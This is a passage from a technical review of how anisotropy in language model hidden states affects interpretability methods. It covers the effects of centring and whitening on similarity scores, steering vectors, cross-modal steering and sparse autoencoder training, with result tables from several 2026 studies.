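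Centring mattered more when they calculated ILO from sentence averages, changing peak ILO by 0.043 on average and by up to 0.127. The largest shifts were in very anisotropic models such as Qwen3-14B and SmolLM3-3B. Averaging shortens the deviations but not the offset, and it shortens them more in long sentences than in short ones, which may explain some of the difference. The uncentred sentence version still had a correlation of 0.93 with transfer.

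Holmström and colleagues caution that ILO was stable in these models but may not be in models whose cone has a different shape. For example, outlier coordinates can control cosine rankings through their variance, which centring does not remove. They recommend publishing any such score with the average random cosine and the number of dominant components.

### Mean-centred steering

An offset does more harm when a researcher adds an average hidden state to the model. In symbols, the decomposition that Jorgensen and colleagues use for texts with some desired property is

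xᵢ = αᵢ f + b + vᵢ

where f is the direction of the property, αᵢ is its strength in text i, b is the common offset and vᵢ is everything else. If the vᵢ are independent and average zero, the mean over many such texts approaches ᾱ f + b, with ᾱ the average strength.

The offset can make up most of this mean. If b has length 3 and ᾱ f has length 0.5, and the two are perpendicular, b accounts for 97% of the mean's squared length. Mean-centring removes the offset by subtracting the average hidden state over ordinary training text, which is approximately b. If ordinary text also has the property to some degree, the subtraction shortens the steering vector but doesn't change its direction.

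The logit-lens results for GPT-2 XL mentioned earlier show the effect. They come from layer 29 and use 200 short stories per genre, all written by GPT-3.5. The table gives the full top five tokens for each genre ("sorce" and "exhilar" are word fragments).

| Genre | Without centring | With centring |
|---|---|---|
| Fantasy | unthinkable, enormous, massive, immense, fateful | enchanted, mystical, magical, awakened, sorce |
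| Science fiction | unthinkable, enormous, massive, immense, fateful | humankind, humanity, mankind, millennia, interstellar |
| Sports | unthinkable, enormous, massive, immense, fateful | exhilar, victorious, triumph, cheering, triumphant |

The genre was present before centring but hard to see. At layer 40, "enchanted" ranked sixth in the uncentred fantasy list, behind words such as "massive" and "unthinkable".

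Subtracting the mean of ordinary text leaves in the steering vector any other trait that distinguishes the target texts from ordinary text. GPT-3.5 wrote all the stories, and none was longer than ten lines, so the fantasy vector may also contain a direction for short, ornate GPT-3.5 prose. Subtracting the mean of the other two genres instead would remove more of these shared traits.

### Effects on what the model writes

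The clearest gain came from function vectors, which are meant to make a model perform a task without examples. Jorgensen and colleagues averaged hidden states from prompts that contained worked examples, such as countries followed by their capitals. Adding the resulting vector while the model processes the prompt "England:" should produce "London". At layer 15 of GPT-J-6B, accuracy averaged over six tasks was 29.2% with the plain average and 45.7% with the centred one. Most of the improvement came from naming capitals and translating English into French, with small gains on antonyms, capitalisation, past tenses and plurals. The work that introduced function vectors used the plain average only as a simple baseline, so these results don't show that centring beats that work's full method.

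In another test, researchers used the average hidden state of affectionate texts to steer GPT-2 Small as it continued toxic comments. Classifiers rated the continuations as less toxic and more positive when this average was centred than when it wasn't. The centred vector also did better than one made by subtracting the hidden states for "Hate" from those for "Love". In a third experiment, steering stories towards a different genre with a centred vector increased the number of words typical of that genre. The only comparison was with no steering, so the result doesn't show how much centring contributed.

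Centring did not help at every layer of GPT-J-6B. Jorgensen and colleagues expected it to help most where anisotropy was strongest, but they found no sign that differences in anisotropy between layers predicted the gain. The average cosine may not capture what determines the gain. Suppose a hidden state is b + u, where b is the offset and u is the part specific to the text. Adding c·b gives (1 + c)b + u. If b is much longer than u, the next normalisation step then shrinks u by a factor of about 1 + c. How much this hurts depends on the steering strength and on how later layers use u.

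### Why a difference between two means needs no centring

Many steering methods use two sets of texts with opposite properties and subtract one mean from the other. In the same notation, with ᾱ₊ and ᾱ₋ for the average strengths in the two sets, the result is

(ᾱ₊ f + b) − (ᾱ₋ f + b) = (ᾱ₊ − ᾱ₋) f

Subtracting one mean from the other cancels the offset exactly, whatever its length. Subtracting a fixed vector from all the hidden states first would shift both means equally and leave their difference unchanged. Jorgensen and colleagues suspected that methods of this kind centre the hidden states implicitly. Their own method also takes a difference of means but uses ordinary text as the second set, which is useful when a property such as a genre has no obvious opposite.

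The offset cancels only if it is the same in both sets. If one set contains more first tokens, or comes from a group of texts with its own mean, some of the offset remains. Dominant directions can also add noise. With 100 unrelated texts in each set, a direction with standard deviation 10 gives the difference a typical random error of 1.4, which could hide a real difference of 1. Matched pairs such as "a chef is happy" and "a chef is sad" reduce this error, because what the two sentences share cancels within each pair.

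### Steering between text and images

In *Cross-Modal Steering Vectors Exist Across Both Image and Text Generation*, Zeng, Subramani and colleagues (2026) tested whether a steering vector from text could steer image generation, and the reverse. They used three recent models, UniAR, Emu3.5 and Liquid, each of which generates text and image tokens with the same weights. For eight concepts, including emotion, age and colour, they made 100 pairs of sentences and 100 pairs of images that differed mainly in the concept. They computed the vectors by averaging the differences in hidden states between the members of each pair, separately for text and images.

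A language model compared each steered output with an unsteered one and picked the one that showed more of the concept. In UniAR's middle layers, text vectors had on average 84% as much effect on images as image vectors did, and image vectors had 74% as much effect on text as text vectors did. In Emu3.5 and Liquid, text vectors often steered images better than image vectors did, but mostly because the image vectors were weak. Vectors for left and right hardly transferred between text and images.

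These models also have strong offsets. The table shows average cosines between random pairs of hidden states in the middle layers, before and after centring.

| Random pair | UniAR | Emu3.5 | Liquid |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two text tokens | 0.75 → 0.17 | 0.36 → 0.15 | 0.51 → 0.09 |
| Two image tokens | 0.74 → 0.16 | 0.45 → 0.18 | 0.50 → 0.07 |
| One of each | 0.65 → −0.17 | 0.17 → −0.16 | 0.42 → −0.08 |

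Zeng and colleagues scaled the hidden states to length 1 and subtracted the midpoint between the text mean and the image mean. This removes the offset that text and images share but leaves the gap between them. Text and images end up on opposite sides of the origin, so the remaining cosines are positive within each medium and negative between the two.

Some of their comparisons need centring. Judging from the figures in the table, the text mean and the image mean in UniAR have a cosine of about 0.87 before centring, which would suggest that the model stores text and images in nearly the same place. After centring, the average happy image and the average happy sentence have a cosine of −0.34. Distances, which centring can't change, are consistent with the corrected figure. The average happy image is 53 times as far from the average happy sentence as from the average sad image.

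In the same layers, however, the happy-minus-sad steering vectors from text and images have a cosine of 0.47, compared with a typical size of 0.016 for random directions. As Zeng and colleagues point out, centring leaves the steering vectors unchanged, so it does not affect this cosine. The model keeps text and images apart but represents the change from sad to happy in partly the same direction for both.

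That similarity helped predict transfer only in some cases. For text vectors applied to images, its rank correlation with the share of the effect achieved was 0.76 in UniAR, but −0.27 in Emu3.5 and −0.12 in Liquid.

### What whitening would change

Whitening also rescales the variances, so it can change results that centring doesn't affect, such as CKA. If a researcher whitened each language's 1,012 sentence vectors separately in a model with 4,096 coordinates, all the sentences would be equally far apart, and CKA would then be exactly 1 for every pair of languages. Whitening should also lower the mixture score in Qwen3-8B from about 0.9 to nearly 0, because it would take about 4,000 components to account for 98% of the variance.

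Whitening can't improve a steering vector in this way. Let W be the invertible matrix that whitens the hidden states, and m₊ and m₋ the two means. Their difference after whitening is W(m₊ − m₋), but the model works in its original coordinates, so the researcher has to multiply by W⁻¹ before adding the vector, which gives m₊ − m₋ again. If the steering vector is instead the average of a single set of texts, the same steps give the mean-centred vector, so only the centring has any effect.

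| Result | Effect of centring | Effect of whitening |
|---|---|---|
| Average random cosine | Falls to about 0 | Falls to about 0 |
| ILO from tokens | Hardly changes in the models tested | Neighbours can change |
| ILO from sentence averages | Changes by up to 0.127 | Neighbours can change |
| CKA and ANC | None | Both can change |
| Mixture score | None | Can change completely |
| Steering vector from one mean | Removes the offset | Same as centring |
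| Steering vector from two means | None | None |

As with linear probes, the result for steering vectors holds only if the correction is invertible. Deleting the dominant directions is not invertible, and it removes any part of f that lies along them.

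## Sparse autoencoders on corrected hidden states

A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is trained to reconstruct the whole hidden state, including any common offset and dominant directions. Correcting a copy of the hidden states before training the SAE can therefore change which features it learns. Researchers have tested centring the states, whitening them, and removing their largest principal component.

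### How anisotropy enters the loss

An SAE turns a hidden state x into feature activations z, then rebuilds x from them:

z = S(W(x − b) + c)

x̂ = Dz + b

The rows of W are the encoder weights of the features, the columns of D are their directions, and b and c are learned biases. S sets negative scores to zero. In a Top-K SAE, it also zeroes all but the k largest scores. Training minimises

average of |x − x̂|² + β · Σ zⱼ

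A ReLU SAE needs the second term to keep most features inactive, but a Top-K SAE usually omits it because k already limits the number of active features.

The squared error is a sum over principal components. If vᵢ is the variance along component i and uᵢ is the error along it as a fraction of that variance, then

average of |x − x̂|² = Σ vᵢuᵢ

Reducing the unexplained share of variance by one percentage point along a direction with variance 1,000 lowers the loss by 10. Perfectly reconstructing a direction with variance 1 lowers it by only 1. The SAE therefore learns high-variance directions first and most accurately, whether or not they contain anything of interest.

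An offset need not do lasting harm, because b can learn it. But b is usually zero at the start of training, so the offset shifts every feature's score then. An outlier coordinate matters only for what it adds to the offset or the variance, because the squared error doesn't depend on the choice of axes.

### Features that never fire

A feature that never fires gets no gradient on its own weights, so it can't improve. Simon and colleagues calculated how many features start out in this state. Their result depends on γ, the ratio of the offset's length |μ| to the spread |σ|:

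1. Each feature starts with a random unit vector w as its encoder weights. The constant part of its score, w · μ, is roughly normally distributed across features, with standard deviation |μ|/√d.
2. The part that varies with the input, w · (x − μ), has a standard deviation of about |σ|/√d.
3. Over N inputs, the varying part peaks at about C standard deviations, where C = Φ⁻¹(1 − 1/N) and Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. For 100,000 inputs, C is 4.26. A feature whose constant part is below −C|σ|/√d therefore never has a positive score.
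4. The share of such features is Φ(−C/γ). The number of coordinates d cancels.

In a Top-K SAE, a positive score isn't enough, because the feature must also be among the k highest. When γ is large, the constant parts decide the ranking and nearly the same k features win on every input. With n features in total, the share that never fires is then approximately

Φ(t − C/γ), where t = Φ⁻¹(1 − k/n)

These formulas give the following values for 8,192 features and k = 64:

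| γ | Dead at the start, ReLU | Dead at the start, Top-K |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 8% | 84% |
| 10 | 33% | 98% |
| 30 | 44% | 99% |

The share of dead features in a ReLU SAE approaches 50%, because half of random vectors point away from the offset. In Qwen3-8B, the average cosine between random pairs of hidden states is 0.99, which corresponds to a γ of about 10 when the states are scaled to equal length. An SAE whose bias started at zero could therefore begin with most of its features dead.

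Simon and colleagues tested the formulas on artificial data with a single outlier coordinate. The number of dead features rose steadily with γ and followed the same curves whether they changed the offset or the spread. They then measured 454 layers of real models, of which only 87 came from language models and the rest from models of images, proteins and DNA. The rank correlation between γ and the share of dead features was 0.82 for ReLU deaths and 0.89 for Top-K deaths.

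The formula overestimates ReLU deaths by 5 to 15 points in some layers of the protein model ESM3, because ESM3's activations have heavier tails than a normal distribution. A few inputs reach eight standard deviations instead of four and revive features that the formula counts as dead. When measuring γ, a few very long hidden states inflate the measured spread and make γ look too small, even though a hidden state's length doesn't affect which of its features rank highest. Simon and colleagues therefore normalised each hidden state first, which raised γ by a median factor of 2.5 in GPT-2.

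### Recovery during training, and centring

Some dead features revive during training. In the artificial data, features whose scores had been too low for the Top-K selection revived within about 200,000 steps, as the scores of the selected features shrank. Features whose scores were always negative revived only as training moved b toward the offset, and they stayed dead when Simon and colleagues froze b. With γ at 30 or more, 75 to 90% of all features were still dead after two million steps.

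The bias changes slowly because each training step moves it by a limited amount, however large the offset is. With Adam, a parameter moves by roughly the learning rate per step, so at a rate of 0.0001 a bias would need about ten million steps to reach 1,000. After 100,000 steps, the bias had covered less than 0.3% of the offset in ESM3, in the protein-structure model AlphaFold3, and in the image generator Stable Diffusion 3.5.

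Starting b at the mean, which is equivalent to centring the hidden states, solves this problem immediately. It cut the share of features dead at the start from 83% to nearly zero in ESM3 and from 98% to under 5% in AlphaFold3. The surviving features were also more useful. In ESM3, a centred SAE with 2,048 features matched 100 of 187 known biological concepts, while an uncentred one with 8,192 features matched 73.

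Centring made little difference to dead features in GPT-2 and Pythia, which have small values of γ. Simon and colleagues could train SAEs without dead features on every language model they tried, but they tried only small ones (GPT-2, Pythia and the encoder ModernBERT). They compared feature quality on artificial data, proteins and images. The case for centring the hidden states of language models with a narrower cone, such as Qwen3-8B, therefore rests more on the mechanism than on direct tests.

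Centring failed in Evo1, a DNA model whose hidden states have 99% of their variance in 4 of 4,096 principal components. After centring, 73% of the autoencoder's features were still dead at the start of training, because Top-K could select only features aligned with those few components. Whitening reduced the share to zero.

### Whitening before training

In *Data Whitening Improves Sparse Autoencoder Learning*, Sarawatula and Klindt (2026) tested whether whitening also makes features more useful. They trained SAEs with 16,384 or 65,536 features on one middle layer each of Pythia-160M and Gemma-2-2B. The ReLU SAEs used three values of β, and the Top-K SAEs used k = 80 or 160.

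This grid gives 12 ReLU settings and 8 Top-K settings, 20 in total. The paper mentions 40 configurations, each trained with and without whitening, but the grid yields 40 only if the whitened and unwhitened versions are counted separately. The comparison therefore appears to rest on 20 pairs of SAEs from two models.

They evaluated the SAEs with SAEBench, a collection of tests for SAEs:

| Measure | ReLU | ReLU, whitened | Top-K | Top-K, whitened |
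|---|---|---|---|---|
| Explained variance | 0.813 | 0.772 | 0.837 | 0.794 |
| Preserved next-token prediction | 0.980 | 0.954 | 0.990 | 0.968 |
| Single-feature probing | 0.757 | 0.812 | 0.754 | 0.809 |
| Spurious correlation removal | 0.176 | 0.271 | 0.311 | 0.304 |
| Targeted probe perturbation | 0.021 | 0.098 | 0.141 | 0.152 |

Single-feature probing measures how accurately one feature predicts the answers to yes-or-no questions about a text, averaged over 35 tasks. Whitening raised this accuracy by about 0.055 for both types of SAE, which is the strongest evidence in its favour. It also lowered explained variance by about 0.04 for both.

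The other two tests switch off 20 features. Spurious correlation removal checks whether this stops a classifier from relying on an irrelevant property, such as gender when it should identify a profession. Targeted probe perturbation checks whether switching off the features for one class harms recognition of only that class. Whitening improved both scores for ReLU SAEs. Their targeted probe perturbation score rose from 0.021 to 0.098, which the paper highlights as a 372% gain, but it remained below the 0.141 of an ordinary Top-K SAE. For Top-K SAEs, neither score changed significantly.

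The ReLU gains may partly reflect a change in sparsity. Sarawatula and Klindt used the same values of β with and without whitening, but whitening changes the scale of the activations that β penalises, so the same β can leave a different number of features active. The published results don't include these numbers. Top-K SAEs avoid the problem because k directly limits how many features are active.

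The experiment also can't separate the effects of whitening and centring, because whitening includes centring and no version used centring alone. Centring probably contributed little in Pythia-160M, since it had little effect on dead features in other Pythia models. Its contribution in Gemma-2-2B is unknown.

To explain the gains, Sarawatula and Klindt simulated two sparse signals mixed into two coordinates and tried over a million pairs of directions. The directions that gave the sparsest activations matched the true signals only after whitening. Whitening is known to help when there are as many signals as coordinates, because it makes the directions of independent signals perpendicular. It can't make all the directions perpendicular for an SAE with far more features than coordinates, so the simulation is only limited evidence about the cause of the gains.

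They suggest that reconstruction got worse because whitening gives every direction equal importance, including those that are mostly noise. That would follow if they measured the error in whitened coordinates, but according to the paper, they undid the whitening before computing the reconstruction loss, which restores the original weights vᵢ. Whitening would still change the encoder's inputs, the sparsity penalty and how fast the SAE learns each direction.

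### Removing the largest component

In *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders*, Delisle and Tan (2026) made a narrower correction. They trained Top-K SAEs with k = 64 on a middle layer of each of ten language models, from Pythia-70M to Llama-3.1-70B. They centred the hidden states in every run, so their results concern uneven variance, not the offset.

In the most affected models, massive activations put 93 to 99.9% of the variance on the first principal component. This makes explained variance misleading. If w is that component's share of the variance and the SAE reconstructs it almost perfectly, then

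unexplained share of the rest ≈ total unexplained share / (1 − w)

In Qwen2.5-7B, w is 99.89%. The SAE left only 0.037% of the total variance unexplained, but 33% of the variance outside the first component.

The dominant component also distorts rankings of important features. Delisle and Tan measured a feature's importance by how much the language model's loss rose when they set the feature to zero. They then trained a second SAE from a different random start and counted a feature as recurring if its direction had a cosine of at least 0.7 with that of a feature in the second SAE. In GPT-2, 47% of all features recurred, but only 5.5% of the 50 most important ones did.

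The reason is that a Top-K SAE can build the same component in many ways. Let p be a unit vector along the component, q a unit vector at right angles to it, and a the value to reconstruct. The SAE can use one feature along p or two tilted features,

f₁ = cos θ · p + sin θ · q

f₂ = cos θ · p − sin θ · q

each with activation a/(2 cos θ). Their q parts cancel, so the reconstruction is exact. Another run can choose a different q and end up with entirely different features. At a tilt of 80 degrees, removing one of the two features leaves a squared error of 8.3a², while removing both leaves only a². Each feature therefore looks extremely important on its own, because removing it leaves the other's q part uncancelled.

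Delisle and Tan avoided this by subtracting the first component from each hidden state before passing it to the SAE, then adding it back to the SAE's output. Adding it back is essential. When they replaced the component with its average value in Qwen2.5-7B, the model's loss rose from 2.6 to 8.4.

The table compares standard SAEs with SAEs trained on hidden states from which the first component has been removed. The last column gives the share of the variance outside that component that each SAE leaves unexplained.

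| Model | Variance in first component | Top 50 found again | All features found again | Unexplained outside it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 96.9% | 5.5% → 73.0% | 46.6% → 44.3% | 14.1% → 13.7% |
| Pythia-1.4B | 96.2% | 6.0% → 92.0% | 62.9% → 58.7% | 22.7% → 22.3% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 96.7% | 39.5% → 94.5% | 66.2% → 68.0% | 25.5% → 24.3% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 99.9% | 6.0% → 99.5% | 47.8% → 61.4% | 33.0% → 21.8% |
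| Gemma-2-9B | 69.3% | 92.0% → 94.5% | 58.1% → 60.6% | 21.7% → 21.5% |

In the affected models, between 4 and 39.5% of top features were found again before the correction, and between 73 and 99.5% after it. The share of all features found again changed little, except in Qwen2.5-7B. So in most models, the correction changed which features ranked highest but did not make the whole set more repeatable.

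Simpler changes had similar effects. Leaving features aligned with the first component out of the ranking, without retraining the SAE, raised the share of recurring top features to between 77.5% and 96%. In GPT-2, ignoring the first token of each text when ranking features raised the share to 70%. Adding a penalty on activation size raised it from 6.4% to 94.9% in GPT-2 and barely changed reconstruction. The penalty works because tilted features need larger activations than one aligned feature. ReLU SAEs already have such a penalty, and 95% to 100% of their top features recurred in every model that Delisle and Tan compared.

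Retraining without the first component had the clearest additional benefit in Qwen2.5-7B. On tokens with massive activations, a standard SAE used about 63 of its 64 active features on that component. Removing it freed those features for other content, and the damage from replacing the model's hidden states with the SAE's output fell by 44%, compared with 0.6% to 10.6% in the other models tested.

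More features also fired in Qwen2.5-7B, where the number active on more than about one token in a thousand rose from 5,098 to 7,638 out of 14,336. Both versions used centred hidden states, so a dominant direction can leave features inactive in a language model too, as in Evo1.

In Qwen2.5-7B, with 64 coefficients in total, whitening reduced the error outside the first component by 39.4%, similar to the 37.6% reduction from removing the component. But whitening raised the total error to 2.4 times its standard value, whereas removing the component lowered it.

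The problem affects SAEs released by other groups to different degrees. For Alibaba's Qwen Scope on unfiltered text, the unexplained share outside the first component was typically about 99 times the total unexplained share. The ratio fell to about 1.03 when Delisle and Tan excluded hidden states with extreme lengths, as Qwen Scope's developers did in training. OpenAI's GPT-2 SAEs had a similarly low ratio because they normalise each hidden state first.

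### Orthogonality penalties on features

Researchers can also constrain the feature directions and leave the hidden states uncorrected. Miller, Draye and Schölkopf (2026), in *Superposition Without Interference?*, added a penalty on the overlap between features to the SAE loss:

λ · Σ (fⱼ · fₖ)², summed over all pairs of features

An analyst may want to change one feature without disturbing others. If the analyst reads features by dot products, adding δfⱼ to a hidden state changes the reading for feature k by δ(fⱼ · fₖ), where fⱼ and fₖ are the unit-length directions of features j and k. If the cosine between them is 0.3, a change of 10 in feature j also changes the reading for feature k by 3.

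Miller and colleagues fine-tuned an SAE with 65,536 features on mathematical text, inserted it halfway through Gemma 2 2B, and then fine-tuned the language model around it. Stronger penalties reduced the overlap between features, and accuracy on GSM8K, a test of school maths problems, did not differ significantly. In one example, they replaced the feature for the name "Mike" with one for the prefix "aqua", and the model wrote about "Aquaman" but still reached the correct answer. They report that the penalty made such changes more isolated.

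The isotropy of hidden states depends on how often and how strongly features fire, as well as on the angles between them. Two perpendicular features with variances of 100 and 1 produce a highly anisotropic cloud. Hidden states can also be isotropic when features aren't perpendicular, since three directions in a plane, 60 degrees apart, produce equal variance in every direction in that plane if their activations are uncorrelated and have equal variance.

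Full orthogonality is also impossible, because a space with 2,304 coordinates can hold only 2,304 mutually perpendicular directions. The typical cosine between 65,536 features can't be lower than about 0.0205 (the Welch bound), and for random directions it is already about 0.0208. The penalty can therefore separate features that training has pushed together, but it can't make them much more orthogonal than random directions.

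Even with the smallest possible overlaps between features, changing one feature by δ would change the dot-product readings of the other 65,535. Each change would be tiny, but their squares would sum to about 27δ². The theorem that Miller and colleagues use to justify the penalty assumes such dot-product readings. Their SAE has a trained encoder and keeps only 20 features active, which should suppress most of the small changes, so it may behave better than the theorem suggests.

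### Benchmark scores, repeatability and readability

These studies use different measures of SAE quality, and a correction that improves one score can leave another unchanged or make it worse. Delisle and Tan applied several measures to the same SAEs. To test readability, they had one language model describe a feature from examples of text where it fires, and another use the description to predict where else it fires. A score of 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. The table shows this score for the 100 most important features, with Qwen2.5-32B writing the descriptions. It also shows the accuracy of text classifiers that use 20 features, averaged over four tasks.

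| Model | Top 50 found again | Readability of top 100 | Classifier accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 5.5% → 73.0% | 0.47 → 0.73 | 75.1% → 74.8% |
| Pythia-1.4B | 6.0% → 92.0% | 0.55 → 0.73 | 78.8% → 79.7% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 6.0% → 99.5% | 0.52 → 0.72 | 78.9% → 79.3% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 39.5% → 94.5% | 0.84 → 0.74 | 79.4% → 79.3% |
| Gemma-2-2B | 87.0% → 93.5% | 0.80 → 0.76 | 80.5% → 80.8% |

Removing the first component made the top features much more repeatable in four of the five models, but classifier accuracy changed by less than one point in all of them. Each classifier uses the features most useful for its task, so it can leave out those that only reconstruct the first component. Single-feature accuracy also did not improve in Pythia-160M or Gemma-2-2B, the two models in which whitening improved single-feature probing. The tasks and SAE sizes differ, but this suggests that removing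 one dominant direction does not explain the benefit of whitening, which may come from evening out the remaining variances.

In Llama-3.1-8B, the top features became more repeatable but less readable. The features that rebuild the first component fire almost only on the first token of a text. A description such as "fires at the start of a text" would predict their activity very well, which probably explains the high score before the correction. A feature can therefore be easy to describe even if it is an arbitrary fragment that another training run would not reproduce.

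A poor SAE can also have highly repeatable features. With a very strong activation penalty in Pythia-1.4B, 98% of the top features recurred. But the SAE used only about 8 features per token and failed to explain 54% of the variance outside the first component, compared with 23% without the penalty.

The readability gains also depend on the test. When Mistral-Small-24B wrote the descriptions, GPT-2's score rose only from 0.67 to 0.72. In a harder version, also using Mistral's descriptions, the second model had to distinguish text where a feature fires from text where only a similar feature does. The scores for both GPT-2 and Qwen2.5-7B fell slightly, from about 0.63 to 0.62. Language models wrote all the descriptions and made all the predictions, so none of these scores directly measures whether people understand the features better.
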